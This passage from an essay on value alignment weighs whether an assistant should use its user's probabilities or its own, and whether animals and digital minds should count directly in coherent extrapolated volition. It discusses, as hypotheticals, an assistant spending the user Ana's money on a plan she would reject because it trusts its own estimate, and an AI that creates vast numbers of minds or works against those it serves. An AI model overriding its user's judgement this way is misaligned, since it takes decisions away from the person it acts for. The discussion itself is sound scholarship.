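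Suppose Ana's weight for some distant people is 0.1, and the assistant can spend her money on a plan that lowers her welfare by 4 units and raises theirs by 100 if it works. Ana thinks the plan has a 20 per cent chance of working, so to her it is worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 − 4 = −2. The assistant puts the chance at 90 per cent, which makes the plan worth 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 − 4 = 5. If Ana doesn't trust the assistant's judgement, she has good reason to object to the spending.

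Her prior includes how she would change her mind in response to evidence, so an assistant that uses it isn't tied to her current opinions. If the assistant has shown that it was right about such plans before, and she would find that convincing, it will also become more confident. Demski argues that using the person's prior loses nothing, because it leads to the same conclusion as the AI's model whenever the person would trust that model.

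The proposal also helps with an ambiguity in Ana's choices, which depend on her weight multiplied by the probability she gives an act of working. A weight of 0.1 and a probability of 20 per cent lead to the same choice as a weight of 0.02 and certainty. If the assistant uses her probabilities, the plan is worth −2 either way. If it substitutes its own 90 per cent, the plan is worth 5 on the first explanation and −2.2 on the second, so the right choice depends on which explanation is correct. The advantage may not last, because new evidence that the plan works would change Ana's mind if she had doubted it but not if she was already certain.

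An obvious objection is that people's beliefs are often bad. Demski answers that the AI should use the prior people would endorse on reflection, not the one that best fits their behaviour. This avoids some foolish errors, but the assistant must then work out what Ana would endorse as well as what she values.

A comment on Demski's proposal, *What about calling it "policy alignment" in analogy with "value alignment"?*, suggests that the right choice depends on what probabilities are. If they measure something objective, such as how real each possible world is, the AI should use its greater intelligence to find the correct ones. If they express how much a person cares about each possible world, the AI should perhaps learn them from the person. On the second view, the probability Ana gives to a world with a flourishing distant civilisation partly measures how much she cares about that world,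 so an assistant that replaced her prior would be changing her values.

Vanessa Kosoy agrees that the AI should use the user's prior, but raises a puzzle. To infer a user's values and prior from behaviour, the AI has to assume that the user acts almost as well as that prior allows. If the AI then uses the same prior, it is hard to see how it could do better than the user.

Kosoy answers that the AI can observe and act in different ways than the user. It might read the camp's records or file an appeal in a foreign court, neither of which Ana can do. It also has a programmable computer. Kosoy treats using this computer as another kind of action and observation, and argues that it lets the AI consider a richer set of hypotheses than the user can, so greater intelligence is a special case of having better equipment.

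Kosoy's approach leaves open what an AI is guaranteed to learn when different hypotheses predict the same observations. This happens with a civilisation too far away to see. The assistant can adopt Ana's beliefs about whether the civilisation exists, but it can't infer from them how much she would care about it.

### Should these beings count only if the user cares?

So far, the prisoners matter to the assistant only as much as they matter to Ana. Korinek and Balwit's *Aligned with Whom?* distinguishes direct goals for AI systems from social ones, which raises the question of whether people other than the user should count in their own right. If the assistant gave the distant people in the first example a weight of 1 regardless of Ana's views, helping them would be worth 100 − 4 = 96, and the assistant wouldn't need to know how much she cares about them.

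In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, the philosopher Adrià Moret defends direct representation for very powerful AI. Moret starts from Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which an AI would try to do what humanity would agree it wanted after much more thought in better circumstances. The standard version extrapolates only the wishes of people alive now. Moret's alternative, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, covers every present and future sentient being the AI could affect, including animals and any digital minds that can feel. It therefore still leaves out the dead and beings too far away for the AI ever to reach.

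Moret compares CEV with a version that extrapolates only the wishes of the AI company's chief executive. After enough thought, the executive might decide to treat everyone fairly, but few people would want to rely on that. Moret argues that animals under CEV would have to rely on humans in the same way, and that factory farming gives reason to doubt that humans would care about them enough, even after reflection. The harm could be enormous, because a civilisation that neglected non-human minds might spread wild animals to other planets or run vast numbers of simulations containing minds that suffer.

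The case for deferring to human values is that they already include caring about others. Moret reports Stuart Russell's argument that people's preferences include the welfare of animals, and that an AI would act on those preferences less short-sightedly than people do. Russell also doubts that people should build an AI that cares more about animals than they do. Yudkowsky thinks that if animals ought to count, an extrapolation of what people want could include them. He adds that programmers who included animals directly would be favouring people who already care about animals over those who don't. He also worries that animals' extrapolated wishes might be very different from ours and lead to results we wouldn't like.

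Moret replies that leaving animals out isn't neutral, because they are also affected, and that strange or violent wishes, such as those of predators, would be counted alongside the wishes of their potential victims. The point about neutrality seems right, since any rule about whose wishes to include favours somebody. The point about wishes is less convincing, because nobody knows what a squirrel would want after long reflection. Direct representation removes the need to estimate Ana's weight for the squirrel, but the AI would still have to work out what the squirrel wants and how to weigh that against what everyone else wants.

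Counting future beings creates another problem, because an AI that tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted could create huge numbers of minds with very simple wishes and satisfy those. Moret proposes counting only the beings that exist when the AI chooses, and adding new ones once they exist. The AI would therefore decide which new minds to create based on the wishes of existing beings.

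Moret does not conclude that anyone should definitely build such an AI. If the AI made many digital minds because they mattered but failed to recognise when they were suffering, the result could be worse than if it had never tried to count them. An error that reversed its goal would be especially terrible, because the AI would work against the wishes of every being it was supposed to help. And if powerful people strongly preferred ordinary CEV, trying to include animals directly might provoke a backlash that left the animals worse off.
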